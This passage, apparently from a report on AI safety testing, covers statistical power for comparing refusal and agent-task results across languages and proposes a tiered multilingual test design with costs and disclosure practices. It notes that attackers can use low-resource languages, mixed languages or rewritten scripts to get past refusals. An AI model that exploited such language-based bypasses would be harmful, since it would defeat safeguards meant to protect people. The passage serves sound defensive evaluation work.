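Detecting a gap takes more tasks when disagreements go in both directions. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of agent reliability, calculates that 157 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point improvement if no task gets worse. In the table, the same gap needs 582 tasks, because many tasks that Claude failed in English succeeded in another language. The study also shows that an exact McNemar test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the usual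 5% level. With 60 tasks, six disagreements make a 10-point gap, so the test would detect a true 5-point improvement only about 8% of the time.

Refusal tests have the same problem. If an evaluator used the institutes' 93 harmful requests, and verdicts in the two languages disagreed as often as the Korean evaluators found across all their tasks (59 of 239 pairs), the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. It would detect the 27-point difference between English and Telugu in Model A's refusals, but could miss the 5-point difference between English and Japanese. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing models' fairness, calculates that even when three-quarters of the disagreements go one way, a test needs about 30 disagreements to detect the imbalance. If verdicts in two languages disagree on a fifth of requests, the test needs 150 requests.

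Repeated runs help up to a point. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. But more runs can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks or for tasks that resemble each other. When Kotawala accounted for questions on the same subject being related, the number of leaderboard comparisons with too few questions rose from four to six out of nine.

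Comparing several languages with English makes it more likely that at least one will appear different by chance. With four languages, an evaluator can lower the permitted false-alarm rate for each from 5% to 1.25%, which raises the number of tasks needed from 211 to about 300. Chance will also tend to exaggerate the result for the language that looks most dangerous, so that result needs confirming on new tasks. A smaller test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the languages are equally safe, so the evaluator should publish the range of gaps that the data still allow.

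### A minimal test design

Nobody can test an agent thoroughly in thousands of languages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers. The first would get full capability coverage, with languages chosen by number of speakers, the presence of threat actors, available resources, and variety of scripts and language families. The second would get basic coverage, and the third a safety floor. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than capability tests, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary users need. The Forum doesn't specify which tests belong in each tier, but the evidence in earlier sections suggests how to divide them.

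| Tier | Possible languages | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Chinese, Russian, Korean and Spanish, with English for comparison | About 300 matched agent tasks, harmful and harmless; locally written tasks; uplift studies where other results justify them |
| Basic | Other widely used languages | Refusal and filter tests; a smaller set of agent tasks that can detect only large gaps |
| Safety floor | As many low-resource languages as possible | Refusal and filter tests, including mixed languages and rewritten scripts |

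The four languages in the full tier are the main non-English ones in the published misuse cases. A developer with its own records of misuse may have reason to choose others.

For each language in the full tier, the evaluator would run every task in three versions: in English, with the request in the other language, and with that request machine-translated back into English. The second version represents actors who use only their own language, and the third represents actors who use translation software. The tools and the language of any victims should stay the same, and token limits should be high enough not to cut runs short in any language. The evaluator would record filter blocks, refusals, attempts and completions separately to get *a* and *c*, with and without the filter. Native speakers should check the translations and grade a random sample of runs in each language, so the evaluator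 can correct for the judge's errors.

With four languages besides English, each task has nine versions (one in English and two for each other language). At five runs per version, 300 tasks require 13,500 runs. If each run costs $5, the total is $67,500, which a large developer can afford but many outside researchers cannot. Translation need not take long. ROK-FORTRESS needed 10 to 25 minutes per prompt, so 300 requests would take 50 to 125 hours per language, plus time for files and tools.

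Uplift studies are much more expensive than agent tests because they need human participants. Suppose 30% of participants complete a task without the model and 50% with it. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 91 people in each group, or 182 for one language. Detecting a 20-point difference in uplift between two languages would take about 720 people in total. It makes sense to start with agent tests and reserve uplift studies for languages where the agent completes many harmful tasks or where people have few alternatives.

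The Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, dialect or script, type of harm, method used to obtain the answer, and disagreement between graders. A single average would hide a serious failure in one language if results in nine others were good. When comparing two languages, testers should also report the number of tasks on which the agent succeeded in each language but not the other, so that readers can repeat the McNemar test.

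For tests involving weapons or advanced cyberattacks, the risk of leaks is a harder problem than cost. Running an open-weight translation model on secure computers avoids sending prompts to an outside company, but technical experts who know the language still have to check the translations. The Forum suggests that national AI institutes could bring these experts together and provide secure facilities.

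Keeping the tasks private also prevents outsiders from finding translation errors, which have distorted the results of several public tests. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing harmless tasks with the same structure, translated by the same method, and by describing the threat model, the baseline and the checks on the translations. Counts of paired results could reveal which language gets around a model's refusals most easily, though not how to carry out an attack. It would therefore be reasonable for the developer to share the counts with an institute first and publish them after fixing the weakness.
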